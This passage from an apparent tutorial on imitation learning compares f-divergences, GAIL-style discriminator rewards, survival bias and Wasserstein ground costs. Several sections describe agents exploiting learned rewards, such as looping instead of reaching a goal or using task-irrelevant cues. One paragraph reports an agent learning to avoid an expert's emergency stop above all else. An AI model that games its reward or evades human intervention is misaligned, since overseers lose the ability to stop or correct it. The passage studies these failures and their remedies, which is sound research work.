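Estimating forward KL from samples can miss its infinite penalty for omitted actions. This can happen even when both distributions are known exactly, if $f(u)$ is averaged only over actions the agent takes. An agent that always picks *a* never produces a *b*, so the penalty for omitting *b* never enters the average. The estimate is $0.5\ln 0.5$, or −0.35, although the true divergence is infinite. Ke and colleagues suggest this is one reason their estimates for forward KL and Jensen–Shannon fell further below the true values than those for reverse KL.

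Their larger experiments, which compared reverse KL with Jensen–Shannon on six robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, are much weaker evidence. Both algorithms learned very slowly and got stuck, so the researchers mixed in 20% of the task's true reward, which an imitating agent isn't supposed to have. With that help, reverse KL scored higher on three robots and about the same on the other three. The demonstrator was also a trained policy with a single way of moving, so the comparison doesn't show how either divergence handles a demonstrator who sometimes passes left of the tree and sometimes right.

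### Does the choice matter on bigger tasks?

On standard benchmarks, the choice of f-divergence seems to matter less than how it is implemented. Ghasemipour and colleagues tested whether the training loop outperforms behavior cloning because it avoids forward KL rather than because it matches states. They trained agents under both directions of KL on four simulated robots. With four demonstrations on the four-legged "ant", behavior cloning scored 82, reverse KL 6,024 and forward KL (through FAIRL) 6,607. On the "half-cheetah", the scores were −62, 8,043 and 7,924. Both directions scored far above cloning, so the direction can't be the main explanation.

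According to the paper, either version could overtake the other with enough tuning, though FAIRL was harder to tune. The comparison did not show whether settling on one mode helps, because here too each demonstrator had a single style. The same researchers also used reverse KL without a demonstrator, to match hand-drawn target distributions such as a spiral or a region of a table. They warned that if such a target has separate clusters, a policy may have great trouble finding them all.

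Arumugam, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Reparameterized Variational Divergence Minimization for Stable Imitation*, tried to run f-VIM at this scale. With forward and reverse KL, it crashed in every environment because the rewards made the policy updates explode. Under f-VIM's usual settings, the forward KL reward is an exponential of the discriminator's raw output, and the reverse KL reward has no lower bound. Such rewards are manageable in ordinary backpropagation, but reinforcement learning is very sensitive to reward scale. Limiting the size of the updates prevented the crashes, but it needed laborious tuning and could still produce poor policies.

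They solved this by restricting every reward to the range from 0 to 1 and moving the awkward formulas into the discriminator's training objective. Forward KL, reverse KL, Jensen–Shannon and total variation then all produced near-optimal agents when the demonstrations included actions. The choice of divergence mattered more when the demonstrations showed only states. In that setting, forward KL and total variation did best on the one-legged hopper, reverse KL did best on the half-cheetah, and none came close to the demonstrator's performance on the ant.

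Arumugam and colleagues also noted that their success with forward KL contradicts the claim that its plain reward carries no signal. They suspected that it worked because their discriminator was imperfect. The arithmetic in the washing machine example suggests that a perfect discriminator would have worked too, provided the policy updates were small.

The fix stabilizes training by removing reverse KL's unbounded penalty. That penalty was the main thing that set reverse KL apart, so its removal may explain why the divergences behaved so similarly after the fix. The reward formula for reverse KL, including the constant, is $\ln u-1$. If the reward must stay between 0 and 1, a perfect discriminator can represent it only for ratios $u$ from about 2.7 to 7.4, and every ratio below 2.7 gets zero reward. An action the demonstrator never takes is then penalized no more than one the demonstrator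 takes half as often as the agent.

### Letting the data choose

If no fixed divergence is best everywhere, the agent could learn one during training. *f-GAIL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) adds a third neural network, alongside the policy and the discriminator, to represent $f^*$. The network's structure forces the function to be convex, and a shift after each update enforces $f(1)=0$, so the network always describes a valid f-divergence. The network is trained to find the divergence that gives the largest difference between agent and demonstrator, on the theory that a larger gap leaves the agent more to learn.

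On six control tasks, agents trained with learned divergences beat behavior cloning and methods based on Jensen–Shannon and reverse KL. On the two-legged "walker", they reached 80% to 95% of the demonstrator's score, compared with 30% to 70% for the fixed divergences. The learned functions had unfamiliar shapes, and similar tasks, such as the hopper and the walker, produced similar functions.

It is less clear which divergence the system found. Multiplying $f$ by ten gives another valid divergence ten times as large, so the family has no largest member. The result must therefore depend partly on the network's size and how long it trains. Zhang and colleagues also scored their agents only on task performance. The divergence that best exposes the current differences between agent and demonstrator need not weigh dangerous differences heavily.

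### Is reverse KL the safe choice?

The tree example supports the usual safety argument for reverse KL, that it keeps the agent close to what the demonstrator does. So does a racing example from Ke and colleagues, in which a car immediately leaves the track and then steers exactly as the demonstrator would there. Under DAgger, where the demonstrator labels the states an agent reaches, there is nothing to correct once the car is off the track. Reverse KL gives a very high penalty because the demonstrator never leaves the track.

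However, safety often consists of doing something extra. Suppose the technician inspects vessels for cracks at random, on 1 run in 100, and the agent never does. Compare that with an agent that copies the technician perfectly, except that on 1 run in 100 it does something the technician never does, such as dropping the vessel:

| Divergence | Agent omits an inspection made on 1% of runs | Agent adds a new accident on 1% of runs |
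|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | ∞ | 0.010 |
| Reverse KL | 0.010 | ∞ |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.0035 | 0.0035 |
| Total variation | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Dropping the inspection adds 0.01 nats to reverse KL, which could easily be lost in training noise. Each direction of KL gives almost no penalty to the mistake that the other penalizes infinitely, and the two symmetric measures penalize both mistakes only slightly. Dropping the inspection would make reverse KL infinite if the technician inspected only visibly cracked vessels and the camera showed the crack, because releasing a cracked vessel uninspected would then be a state-action pair that the technician never produces. Reverse KL therefore penalizes dropping a precaution much more heavily when the recorded state includes the reason for the precaution.

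Demonstrations also can't establish that the infinite penalty applies, because no finite set of them can show that the demonstrator never takes an action. An action missing from 1,000 independent runs could still have a probability of about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Similarly, Ke and colleagues noted that without further assumptions, the only upper bound on reverse KL that samples can provide is infinity, which doesn't help in choosing between policies. They added that the discriminator has to learn an unbounded function, and that learning it correctly may take exponentially many samples.

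In practice, programmers limit the penalty. Ghasemipour and colleagues clipped the discriminator's log-odds to between −10 and 10, so the largest penalty for an action was 10. Causing a disaster once in 10,000 steps would then lower an agent's average reward by only 0.001 per step. Matching the demonstrator's ordinary movements slightly more closely could easily outweigh this.

A demonstrator who can answer questions during training would help. Ke and colleagues proved that the reverse KL between whole trajectories then reduces to something much simpler. For runs of $T$ steps,

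$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_\pi(\tau)\,\|\,\rho_D(\tau)\big)=T\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_D(\cdot|s)\big)\Big].$$

This approach only requires asking what the demonstrator would do in the states the agent reaches, not estimating how often either one visits a state. But its performance guarantee assumes that the demonstrator takes every action with probability at least $c$, and the error bound contains a factor of $1/c$. The bound is therefore loosest for demonstrators who almost never take some actions, and it doesn't apply to those who never take them.

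Their more practical suggestion is to use a separate penalty for this instead of relying on the divergence. If the engineers know that the demonstrator avoids obstacles, and the data support this, they can add a penalty for hitting obstacles. Someone has to list the dangers in advance, but the penalty works even for a danger that appears in no demonstration, and its size doesn't depend on an estimated ratio.

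### A reward found by automated search

All the rewards so far started from a divergence that somebody had already written down. Chirra and colleagues searched for the reward function directly. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, received pairs of existing functions with their scores and wrote new ones that combined them. The researchers trained agents with 200 candidates on one small arcade game, *Space Invaders*, and kept those whose agents ended up closest to the demonstrator in Wasserstein distance. The winner was

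$$r=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(\ln u)\,\big[\tanh(\ln u)+1\big]=\frac{u^3}{(1+u)(1+u^2)}.$$

It is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0.25 at $u=1$. On *Space Invaders*, it cut the Wasserstein distance by 20% and raised the game score by 12.5% compared with Jensen–Shannon, the best standard reward. It also did clearly better on two other arcade games. On simulated robots, it had the highest average score, though reverse KL had a slightly higher median. FAIRL's reward did poorly in both settings. A second, independent search produced very similar curves.

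The new reward beat Jensen–Shannon in three of the five discriminator regularization settings tested, one of which used no regularization, and lost in the other two.

Chirra and colleagues attribute the improvement to how the new reward treats low ratios. During training, most of the agent's actions had log ratios between −1 and 0, with a tail reaching about −2 that they associate with near-random behavior. At −2, the Jensen–Shannon reward is still 18% of its value for an exact match, while the new reward is less than 1% of its own. They also suspect that the new reward's upper limit of 1 helps, as bounded rewards often do in reinforcement learning.

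The function their search found appears to correspond to an unnamed f-divergence, although they write that it does not correspond to a valid one and so lacks theoretical guarantees. The function always rises with $u$, so it passes the test given earlier, and integrating it produces a convex $f$.

In the three-action problem, the divergence is 0.157 for the mixture that picks *c* 44% of the time and 0.216 for always picking *a*. The new reward trains more reliably than the older ones in several settings, but it still ranks driving into the tree above choosing a side.

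## How do agents exploit a reward learned by a discriminator?

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the method Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, trains an agent and a discriminator against each other. The discriminator estimates $D(s,a)$, the probability that a state-action pair came from the demonstrator, and the agent earns

$$r(s,a)=-\ln\big(1-D(s,a)\big).$$

(Ho and Ermon defined $D$ the opposite way, as the probability that the pair came from the agent.) A perfect discriminator has $D=u/(1+u)$, so this is the Jensen–Shannon reward $\ln(1+u)$ from the last section.

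In Ho and Ermon's experiments, GAIL reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's score on most of the simulated robots with very few demonstrations. On the humanoid it matched the demonstrator, while behavior cloning never got past 60%. Later researchers found that a high score can reflect less imitation than it seems to, because the agent may receive reward simply for keeping the episode going. They also found that the discriminator may rely on details unrelated to the task.

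### The sign of the reward

Two other formulas are common:

| Name | Formula | In terms of $u$ | $u=0.01$ | $u=1$ | $u=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (GAIL) | $-\ln(1-D)$ | $\ln(1+u)$ | 0.01 | 0.69 | 4.6 |
| Negative | $\ln D$ | $\ln\frac{u}{1+u}$ | −4.6 | −0.69 | −0.01 |
| Neutral | $\ln D-\ln(1-D)$ | $\ln u$ | −4.6 | 0 | 4.6 |

All three formulas increase with $u$, so they rank actions the same way by similarity to the demonstrator's, but they give different rewards for an extra step. An agent that matches the demonstrator perfectly gains 0.69 per step under the first formula, loses 0.69 under the second and gets zero under the third.

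If every run lasts $T$ steps, adding a constant $c$ to the reward adds $c(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{T-1})$ to every policy's total, so the ranking of policies stays the same. But if the agent can influence when a run ends, a positive constant gives the agent an incentive to keep going, and a negative one gives it an incentive to stop. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) call these effects survival bias and termination bias, respectively, in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*.

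The bias alone can produce respectable scores. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) replaced the discriminator with one that always output 0.5, so the agent earned 0.69 per step whatever it did. Without using any demonstrations, the agent reached about a third of the demonstrator's score and beat behavior cloning on the one-legged hopper, where a run ends if the robot falls.

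### A loop that pays more than the goal

Kostrikov and colleagues also give an example in which the bias does harm. There are two ordinary states, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and a goal that ends the run. The demonstrator goes from $s_1$ to $s_2$ to the goal. The agent goes from $s_1$ to $s_2$, back to $s_1$, to $s_2$ again and only then to the goal. Counting steps without discounting, a perfect discriminator produces these rewards:

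| Step | Demonstrator's share | Agent's share | $u$ | $\ln(1+u)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1\to s_2$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.69 |
| $s_2\to s_1$ | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| $s_2\to$ goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 | 1.10 |

(The paper prints 0.3 and 0.477 for the nonzero rewards, which are base-10 logarithms. The conclusion is the same.) With a discount factor of 0.99, the two paths earn

$$\text{demonstrator: } 0.69+0.99(1.10)=1.78,$$
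$$\text{agent: } 0.69+0+0.98(0.69)+0.97(1.10)=2.44.$$

The detour earns 37% more reward than the demonstrator's path. Going back and forth forever would earn 34.8, so an agent that maximizes this reward would never reach the goal.

Retraining the discriminator doesn't remove the incentive to loop. If the agent copies the demonstrator exactly, each of its two steps earns 0.69, for a discounted total of 1.38. Looping forever is worth 34.8 if the return step still earns nothing, so the next policy update moves the agent away from copying the demonstrator exactly.

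This does not depend on the details of the example. Jena and colleagues considered a discriminator that gives a fixed reward for the demonstrated action and nothing for any other. If the discount factor is above 0.618 (in practice it is usually close to 1), looping just before the goal gives the agent a higher return than finishing, however long the path.

Switching to a different f-divergence doesn't help by itself, because the divergence doesn't determine the reward's constant offset. Replacing $f(u)$ with $f(u)+c(u-1)$ leaves the divergence unchanged, since $u-1$ averages to zero over the agent's behavior, but it raises the reward $u f'(u)-f(u)$ by $c$. Every f-divergence therefore has a family of rewards, some of which encourage the agent to stall and others to quit.

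### Rewarding what comes after the end

In ordinary code, the agent gets no reward after the last step of a run, which is equivalent to a reward of zero at every later step. Whether zero is good or bad depends on the rewards at the other steps.

Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), by Kostrikov and colleagues, learns the reward for the steps after a run ends. When a run ends, the agent enters an extra state and stays there. This state appears in both the demonstrations and the agent's runs, and the discriminator scores it like any other. In the three-state example, if the agent copies the demonstrator exactly, every step now earns 0.69, including those after the goal, for a total of 69.3. One detour lowers the total to 68.6, and looping forever lowers it to 34.8.

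Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach for a block or push one block next to another. People had demonstrated both tasks with a virtual-reality headset. With 600 demonstrations, the positive reward failed completely without the extra state, while DAC learned quickly.

The strongest evidence comes from *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021), a study of more than 500,000 trained agents. In five of its ten tasks, a run lasts longer if the agent does well, usually because the robot hasn't fallen over. On these tasks, GAIL's positive reward did much better than the others without the extra state, but that advantage disappeared when the state was added. Much of the apparent merit of GAIL's reward was therefore a bonus for staying upright.

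### Neutral rewards and several ways to finish

Jena and colleagues proposed using the neutral reward instead, since it can charge the agent for the undemonstrated half of each loop. They compared the options in small grid worlds, with 1,000 demonstrations from a trained program. In the first two worlds, a run can end early only at the goal. In the other three, the agent can also end it by failing, for example by opening the wrong one of four doors (GoToDoor) or stepping in lava (DistShift). The table gives success rates:

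| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant −0.69, no demonstrations | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| DAC | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

Agents with the positive reward ran until the time limit. In the empty room, a constant penalty per step did as well as any learned reward (third row), so task success there is weak evidence of imitation.

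DAC's 26% on GoToDoor is about what an agent would get by opening a door at random. This may be because the reward barely depends on how the run ends. In the three-state example, the state after the end supplies 67.9 of the 69.3 available reward and is the same however the run ended, so an agent that finishes the wrong way loses only about 1% of its total. Training noise can easily hide a difference that small. Jena and colleagues did not test a version in which that state also records how the run ended. They also rebuilt DAC on a different reinforcement learning algorithm from the original, so the comparison isn't quite fair to DAC.

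The neutral reward can also fail. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) tested eight reward formulas on six simulated control tasks. On a scale where 1 is roughly the demonstrator's level, the neutral reward scored 1.1 on the half-cheetah but about 0 on the ant, the hopper and the walker. GAIL's positive reward scored above 0.9 on all six tasks, and Wang concluded that survival bias may be less common than people think.

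Survival bias probably helps on many of these tasks, because a robot that falls ends its run, so rewarding survival also rewards what the task requires. The neutral reward, $\ln u$, has the opposite bias. Its average over the agent's own behavior is exactly minus the reverse KL divergence, so the average reward per step is negative until the agent matches the demonstrator perfectly. The penalty is largest early in training, when the discriminator can easily tell the two apart, and the agent can end it by falling over. Kostrikov and colleagues had noticed the same tendency to finish early.

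Even a positive reward can fail if its offset is too large. Wang compared $D$ with $e^D$, which ranks actions identically but gives at least 1 for any step. On the ant task, $D$ matched the demonstrator and $e^D$ scored zero, perhaps because the guaranteed reward outweighed the difference between good and bad steps.

In Wang's experiments on a two-legged walking task, switching to the Wasserstein distance did not solve the problem. The negative reward failed both with ordinary discriminators and with ones trained for that distance. With either type of discriminator, whether the neutral reward succeeded depended on the reinforcement learning algorithm.

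In Orsini and colleagues' study, combining two remedies, the neutral reward and DAC's extra state, worked best on every task with computer-generated demonstrations. Fixing the length of every run is simpler. The documentation for imitation, a software library for these methods, warns against testing in environments where run length varies, and the accompanying paper, *imitation* (2022), notes that such environments have confounded earlier evaluations.

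*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes the same problem in a setup with no discriminator. An expert watches an agent and can trigger an emergency stop, which ends the run. Even when the researchers set the added reward to zero everywhere, the agent learned to avoid being stopped above all else, and its success rate collapsed. They fixed this by still counting the value of the state that would have come next, so that the agent no longer lost all future value when a run ended.

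### What the discriminator looks at

A discriminator learns to tell the demonstrator's recordings from the agent's, and it can use any difference between them. Early in training, the useful differences are obvious because the demonstrator lifts a block while the agent flails. As the agent improves, those differences shrink, and any differences irrelevant to the task become the best remaining cues.

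In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (TRAIL), Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated arm to lift a red cube, using camera images and 100 human demonstrations. When they added two blocks that played no part in the task, the discriminator reached perfect accuracy by memorizing where the blocks stood at the start of each demonstration. The agent can't change its starting layout, so nothing it did could make it look like the demonstrator.

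To check the diagnosis, they started the agent's training runs from the layouts in the demonstrations, so that the discriminator could no longer identify the agent by the block positions. The agent's performance improved greatly. They also showed the discriminator 25 new human demonstrations, and it classified them as the agent's.

TRAIL tells the discriminator what to ignore by example. The first 10 frames of a run contain almost no task behavior, so anything that distinguishes the demonstrator's early frames from the agent's must be irrelevant. Whenever the discriminator gets at least half of these frames right, training on them goes into reverse until it forgets the cue. Both methods below also restart a run once it begins to score well, which keeps successes rare in the agent's data and leaves success itself as a usable cue. The scores count the steps on which the cube was lifted, out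 of 200:

| Method | Cube alone | With two extra blocks | Extra blocks, no image distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL with restarts | 165 | 30 | 5 |
| TRAIL | 155 | 180 | 10 |

The last column shows that TRAIL failed too without a more ordinary precaution, which is to randomly change the brightness, cropping and color of the training images.

The score of 165 on the easy task is less reassuring than it looks. Żołna and colleagues trained agents with a reward that was always 1 for the demonstrator's frames and 0 for the agent's, as if a discriminator had relied entirely on irrelevant cues. These agents still got about half of TRAIL's score, probably because the learning algorithm also replayed the demonstrations, so an agent could learn much of the task from them even though its own actions always received 0.

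Changing the f-divergence wouldn't have helped here. The agent's starting layouts almost never match any of the 100 recorded ones, so the two sets of images don't overlap in the data. Both directions of KL are then infinite and Jensen–Shannon is at its maximum, however well the agent lifts the cube. More demonstrations would gradually fill in the layouts, but they wouldn't help with another of the paper's tests, in which the demonstrator's gripper was a different color from the agent's, because the colors would still differ. The designer has to make the reward ignore color, either by constraining the discriminator or by choosing a ground cost that doesn't depend on it.

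General-purpose regularization, which limits how finely a network can fit its data, also can't determine which cues are relevant to the task. The discriminator needs block positions to detect whether the red cube has moved. Żołna and colleagues tried spectral normalization, which limits how sharply the output can change with the input, but it still failed with the extra blocks. They add that strong regularization may make the problem worse when the irrelevant cue is easier to learn than the relevant one.

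### Cues that hold in one setting but not another

The starting layout was beyond the agent's control, so it made the reward useless but gave the agent nothing to exploit. A cue that the agent can control is more dangerous. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023) gives the analogy of a camera operator who is paid according to the output of a classifier that tells cows from camels by the background. The operator may film scenery with no animal in it.

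Their remedy assumes that the data come from several settings, such as different demonstrators or successive versions of the agent. A relevant cue should work equally well in all of them. They multiply the discriminator's output by a number $w$, fixed at 1, and add a penalty to its loss $L$:

$$L+\lambda\,\Big\|\nabla_w L\,\big|_{w=1}\Big\|^2.$$

If the discriminator's confidence is right for a setting, changing $w$ slightly wouldn't reduce the loss there, so the penalty is zero. If a cue is reliable in one setting and misleading in another, no single level of confidence is right for both.

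With 10 demonstrations and one of the two learning algorithms tested, the penalty raised GAIL's average score on the ant from 2,163 to 4,291, about the demonstrator's level. On the half-cheetah, it raised the score from 942 to 2,353, a quarter of the demonstrator's. With the other algorithm, a standard gradient penalty did better than this one on the half-cheetah. Scores varied widely between training runs in all of these tests.

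It is hard to tell what caused the gains, because nobody deliberately added an irrelevant cue to these robot tasks and the penalty may have worked as ordinary regularization. Ovinnikov and Buhmann leave the connection between such cues and reward hacking for future work. They argue that the problem affects both f-divergences and Wasserstein distances, since in practice both rely on a trained network to separate the two sets of data.

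### Discriminators that are too strong or too weak

Irrelevant cues can let a discriminator classify every step correctly. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025), a review of methods for robot motion, describes the same result early in training, when the agent moves very differently from the recordings. The reward then gives the agent almost no indication of which steps were better. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) examined the problem in adversarial motion priors, the method that PDM outperformed earlier. When the researchers stopped updating the policy but kept training the discriminator, the rewards for the same behavior varied widely.

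Changing the distance can help directly with this failure, unlike the others. A Wasserstein distance shrinks as the agent gets closer to the demonstrator, even when the two have no behavior in common.

Work on language models reports the opposite problem, in which the discriminator falls behind the policy. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a model to reason by rewarding each token (a word or piece of a word) with a discriminator's output. If the discriminator gets only one update per policy update, its reward becomes noisy and exploitable. The researchers updated it several times per round, trained it on old outputs as well as new ones, and capped each token's reward.

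The most recent test, *KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026), applies GAIL to a two-player tabletop game where magnetic pegs hit a ball. The agent drifted passively toward the center. When only the distance between peg and ball changed, the discriminator's output sensibly always favored being closer, but the effect was too small. The estimated probability moved only between 0.50 and 0.52, which gives a GAIL reward between 0.69 and 0.74. The agent therefore received 0.69 whatever it did and at most 0.05 more for playing well.

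Sohm and colleagues avoid blaming the narrow range for the bad play. The demonstrator's commands never exceeded 0.2 meters per second, while the agent's were at its limit of 1.0 on 99.65% of steps, so the discriminator may have used speed instead. But if the agent moved that fast throughout training, a simple speed threshold would have classified nearly every step correctly, which is hard to reconcile with the discriminator's accuracy of 55% to 60%.

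Theory offers limited support for regularization. In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that with a quadratic penalty on the reward and a KL penalty on the policy, the gap between agent and demonstrator shrinks in proportion to $1/K+1/N$, for $K$ practice runs and $N$ demonstrations. But the gap they measure includes the penalties, and learning quickly doesn't prevent the agent from exploiting a reward that depends on the wrong things.

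### Half a million agents

Orsini and colleagues wanted to know which of the many design choices in these systems matter. They varied dozens of settings at random, so that no conclusion would rest on one lucky configuration, and used 11 demonstrations per task. Besides the extra state after the end of a run, their main findings were:

- Rescaling the observations often mattered more than the choice of reward or learning algorithm, but it helped on some tasks and hurt on others.
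- Of seven ways to regularize the discriminator, spectral normalization was best overall. Dropout and weight decay, two standard techniques from ordinary machine learning, did about as well as the gradient penalty that specialists favor.
- On the four easiest tasks, which were often the only ones earlier papers had used, agents did very well without any explicit regularization.
- Without regularization, the discriminator worked best when it learned 100 times or more slowly than the agent.

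Some of these conclusions changed when the demonstrations came from people. The researchers could compare human and synthetic demonstrations on two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand. With human data, regularization mattered more and smaller discriminators did better, which suggests that a person's quirks are easier to memorize than a program's. Hiding the actions from the discriminator also helped, although with synthetic data it had usually been better to show them. The best reward changed from the neutral one to GAIL's positive one.

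That last reversal probably isn't survival bias, because the agent's runs on these tasks always last exactly 200 steps. Orsini and colleagues point instead to the divergences the two rewards correspond to. The human demonstrators paused to think and stopped when they felt they were done, so their recordings varied in length, and an agent held to 200 steps may be unable to reproduce them. The neutral reward corresponds to reverse KL, which has an unbounded penalty. Because the penalty is finite under Jensen–Shannon, the divergence for the other reward, an agent that can't copy the demonstrators exactly can still gain by getting closer.

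The choice of divergence did seem to matter here, but two tasks are limited evidence, and some of the hammering demonstrations appear to have been failures. Most imitation methods became well regarded after tests on demonstrations from trained programs, which don't pause as human demonstrators do.

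## What does the Wasserstein distance notice, and what does it overlook?

A Wasserstein distance can rank two agents that share no behavior with the demonstrator, but the ranking depends on the ground cost. A poor ground cost can place a fatal state very close to a safe one. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) lists the choice of ground cost among the decisions that make these methods succeed or fail.

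### Transport plans and critics

The block-stacking example used the primal form of the distance, which is the total cost $\sum_{x,y}T(x,y)\,c(x,y)$ of the cheapest transport plan $T$. With $q$ for the agent and $p$ for the demonstrator, every plan has to satisfy

$$\sum_y T(x,y)=q(x),\qquad \sum_x T(x,y)=p(y).$$

The two constraints require the plan to move all of the agent's probability and to give each demonstrated state exactly its share. Finding the best plan requires knowing every state the agent visited, so a program can't compute it until the run is over.

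The dual form replaces the plan with a critic, a function $f$ that gives every state a score:

$$W(q,p)=\max_f\;\mathbb{E}_p[f]-\mathbb{E}_q[f]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad f(y)-f(x)\le c(x,y)\ \text{ for all } x,y.$$

The constraint limits the critic's slope, so moving a unit of probability from $x$ to $y$ can't raise the average score by more than $c(x, y)$. The difference between the two average scores therefore can't exceed the cost of any transport plan. Kantorovich and Rubinstein proved in 1958 that the best critic's difference equals the minimum transport cost when $c$ is a metric, which requires, among other things, that $c(x, y) = c(y, x)$.

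*Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xiao, Ziesche and colleagues, 2019) uses the critic's score as the agent's reward. The training loop is the same as GAIL's, except that the critic replaces the discriminator.

Like the f-divergences, the Wasserstein distance doesn't determine the reward's constant offset, because adding a constant to $f$ changes neither the constraint nor the difference between the averages. This may be why switching to it didn't fix the reward-sign problem in Wang's experiments.

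### A walk along a cliff

Suppose the demonstrator walks along a cliff, 10 cm from the edge. Agent A's path runs 1 cm beyond the edge, and agent B's runs 50 cm inland. The recordings contain only positions on a map.

| Measure | Agent A (over the edge) | Agent B (inland) |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein, Euclidean ground cost | 11 cm | 40 cm |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Reverse KL | ∞ | ∞ |
| Wasserstein, plus 50 cm for crossing the edge | 61 cm | 40 cm |

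Neither agent visits any state that the demonstrator visited, so Jensen–Shannon and reverse KL can't rank them. The Wasserstein distance with a Euclidean ground cost (straight-line distance) can, but it gives the higher rank to the agent that falls.

The Wasserstein distance also gives little weight to rare disasters. An agent that follows the demonstrator's line on 99% of steps and agent A's line on the other 1% has a distance of 0.11 cm. An agent that always walks 11 cm from the edge is slightly safer than the demonstrator, but its distance is 1 cm, about nine times as large.

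The critic can also reward the agent for going past the demonstrator's line. When trained against agent B, it reaches the maximum of 40 as long as its score drops by 1 for every centimeter from the demonstrator's line to B's. Its scores elsewhere are largely unconstrained. One critic that reaches the maximum gives a higher score the farther the agent goes toward the sea, so the reward keeps rising past the demonstrator's line and over the edge. Retraining will correct this, but only after the agent has entered that region.

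The last row of the table gets the order right by adding a surcharge $K$ whenever the edge lies between two positions:

$$c(x,y)=\lVert x-y\rVert+K\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{the edge lies between } x \text{ and } y].$$

Any $K$ above 29 cm is enough. But to write this down, an engineer has to know where the edge is, that crossing it is bad, and how long a detour is worth making to avoid it. An engineer who knows all that could just add a penalty for crossing the edge, as Ke and colleagues suggested for obstacles.

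Recording more data could also help. If the state included height and the recording continued after a 20-meter fall, even the Euclidean distance would put agent A about 2,000 cm away. But simulators often end the run when a robot falls, so they don't record those states.

### Why critics usually measure in straight lines

The slope constraint applies to every pair of states, which is far too many to check. Most programmers use a gradient penalty instead, which adds a term like this to the critic's training loss:

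$$\lambda\,\big(\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert_2-1\big)^2.$$

The length of the gradient is the steepest rate at which the critic's score changes per unit of Euclidean distance in its input. If it never exceeds 1, then $f(y)-f(x)\le\lVert x-y\rVert_2$, which is the constraint for a Euclidean ground cost specifically. Anyone who uses the gradient penalty has therefore chosen that ground cost, perhaps unintentionally. In the cliff example, the critic's score can't drop by more than 1 per centimeter, so it can't represent a sharp drop in value at the edge.

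Yan, Schwing and Wang (2024), in *Offline Imitation from Observation via Primal Wasserstein State Occupancy Matching*, treat this as a reason to abandon the dual form. That seems too strong, because the restriction comes from the penalty. Xiao and colleagues had already used a dual method that works with any ground cost. They drew pairs consisting of one agent state $x$ and one demonstrated state $y$, and penalized the critic by

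$$\tfrac{1}{4\varepsilon}\,\max\big(0,\;f(y)-f(x)-c(x,y)\big)^2,$$

which is zero unless that pair breaks the constraint. A small $\varepsilon$ makes violations expensive. They remarked that the ground cost could encode knowledge about the task, but in their experiments they used the Euclidean one.

With one demonstration of about 50 steps, their agents approached the demonstrator's performance on all nine control tasks. GAIL needed more than 80 demonstrations to do the same on a reaching task. On the humanoid, their method got worse with more demonstrations, possibly because the demonstrator varied more.

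The ground cost plays no part in GAIL. GAIL's two terms are logarithms of probabilities, so their sum is never above zero and the constraint holds for every non-negative ground cost. This reading differs slightly from that of Xiao and colleagues, who also describe GAIL as the special case in which every move has the same cost.

Later critics still use the slope limit. In *Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025), the critic is the gap between the outputs of a trained network and a fixed random one. Training shrinks this gap on the demonstrator's data and widens it on the agent's. The slope limit restricts how fast the gap can change as the input changes, which ties the gap to a distance between inputs.

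### Using up the demonstrations

Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2020), in *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning*, avoided the critic altogether. Their method, PWIL, builds a transport plan one step at a time while the agent is still acting:

1. At the start of a run, give each of the $D$ demonstrated state-action pairs a weight of $1/D$.
2. When the agent takes a step, give that step a weight of $1/T$, where $T$ is the maximum length of a run.
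3. Move the step's weight onto the nearest demonstrated pair that still has room. If the pair fills up, remove it and move the rest to the next nearest.
4. Add up the weight moved times the distance it traveled. This is the step's cost $c_t$.
5. Pay the agent $\alpha\exp(-\beta T c_t/\sqrt{n})$, where $n$ is the number of state and action dimensions and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants (both 5 in the main experiments).

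Each step takes the best match still available, even when saving that match for a later step would lower the total cost, so the total is an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance. In the researchers' measurements, the two were close.

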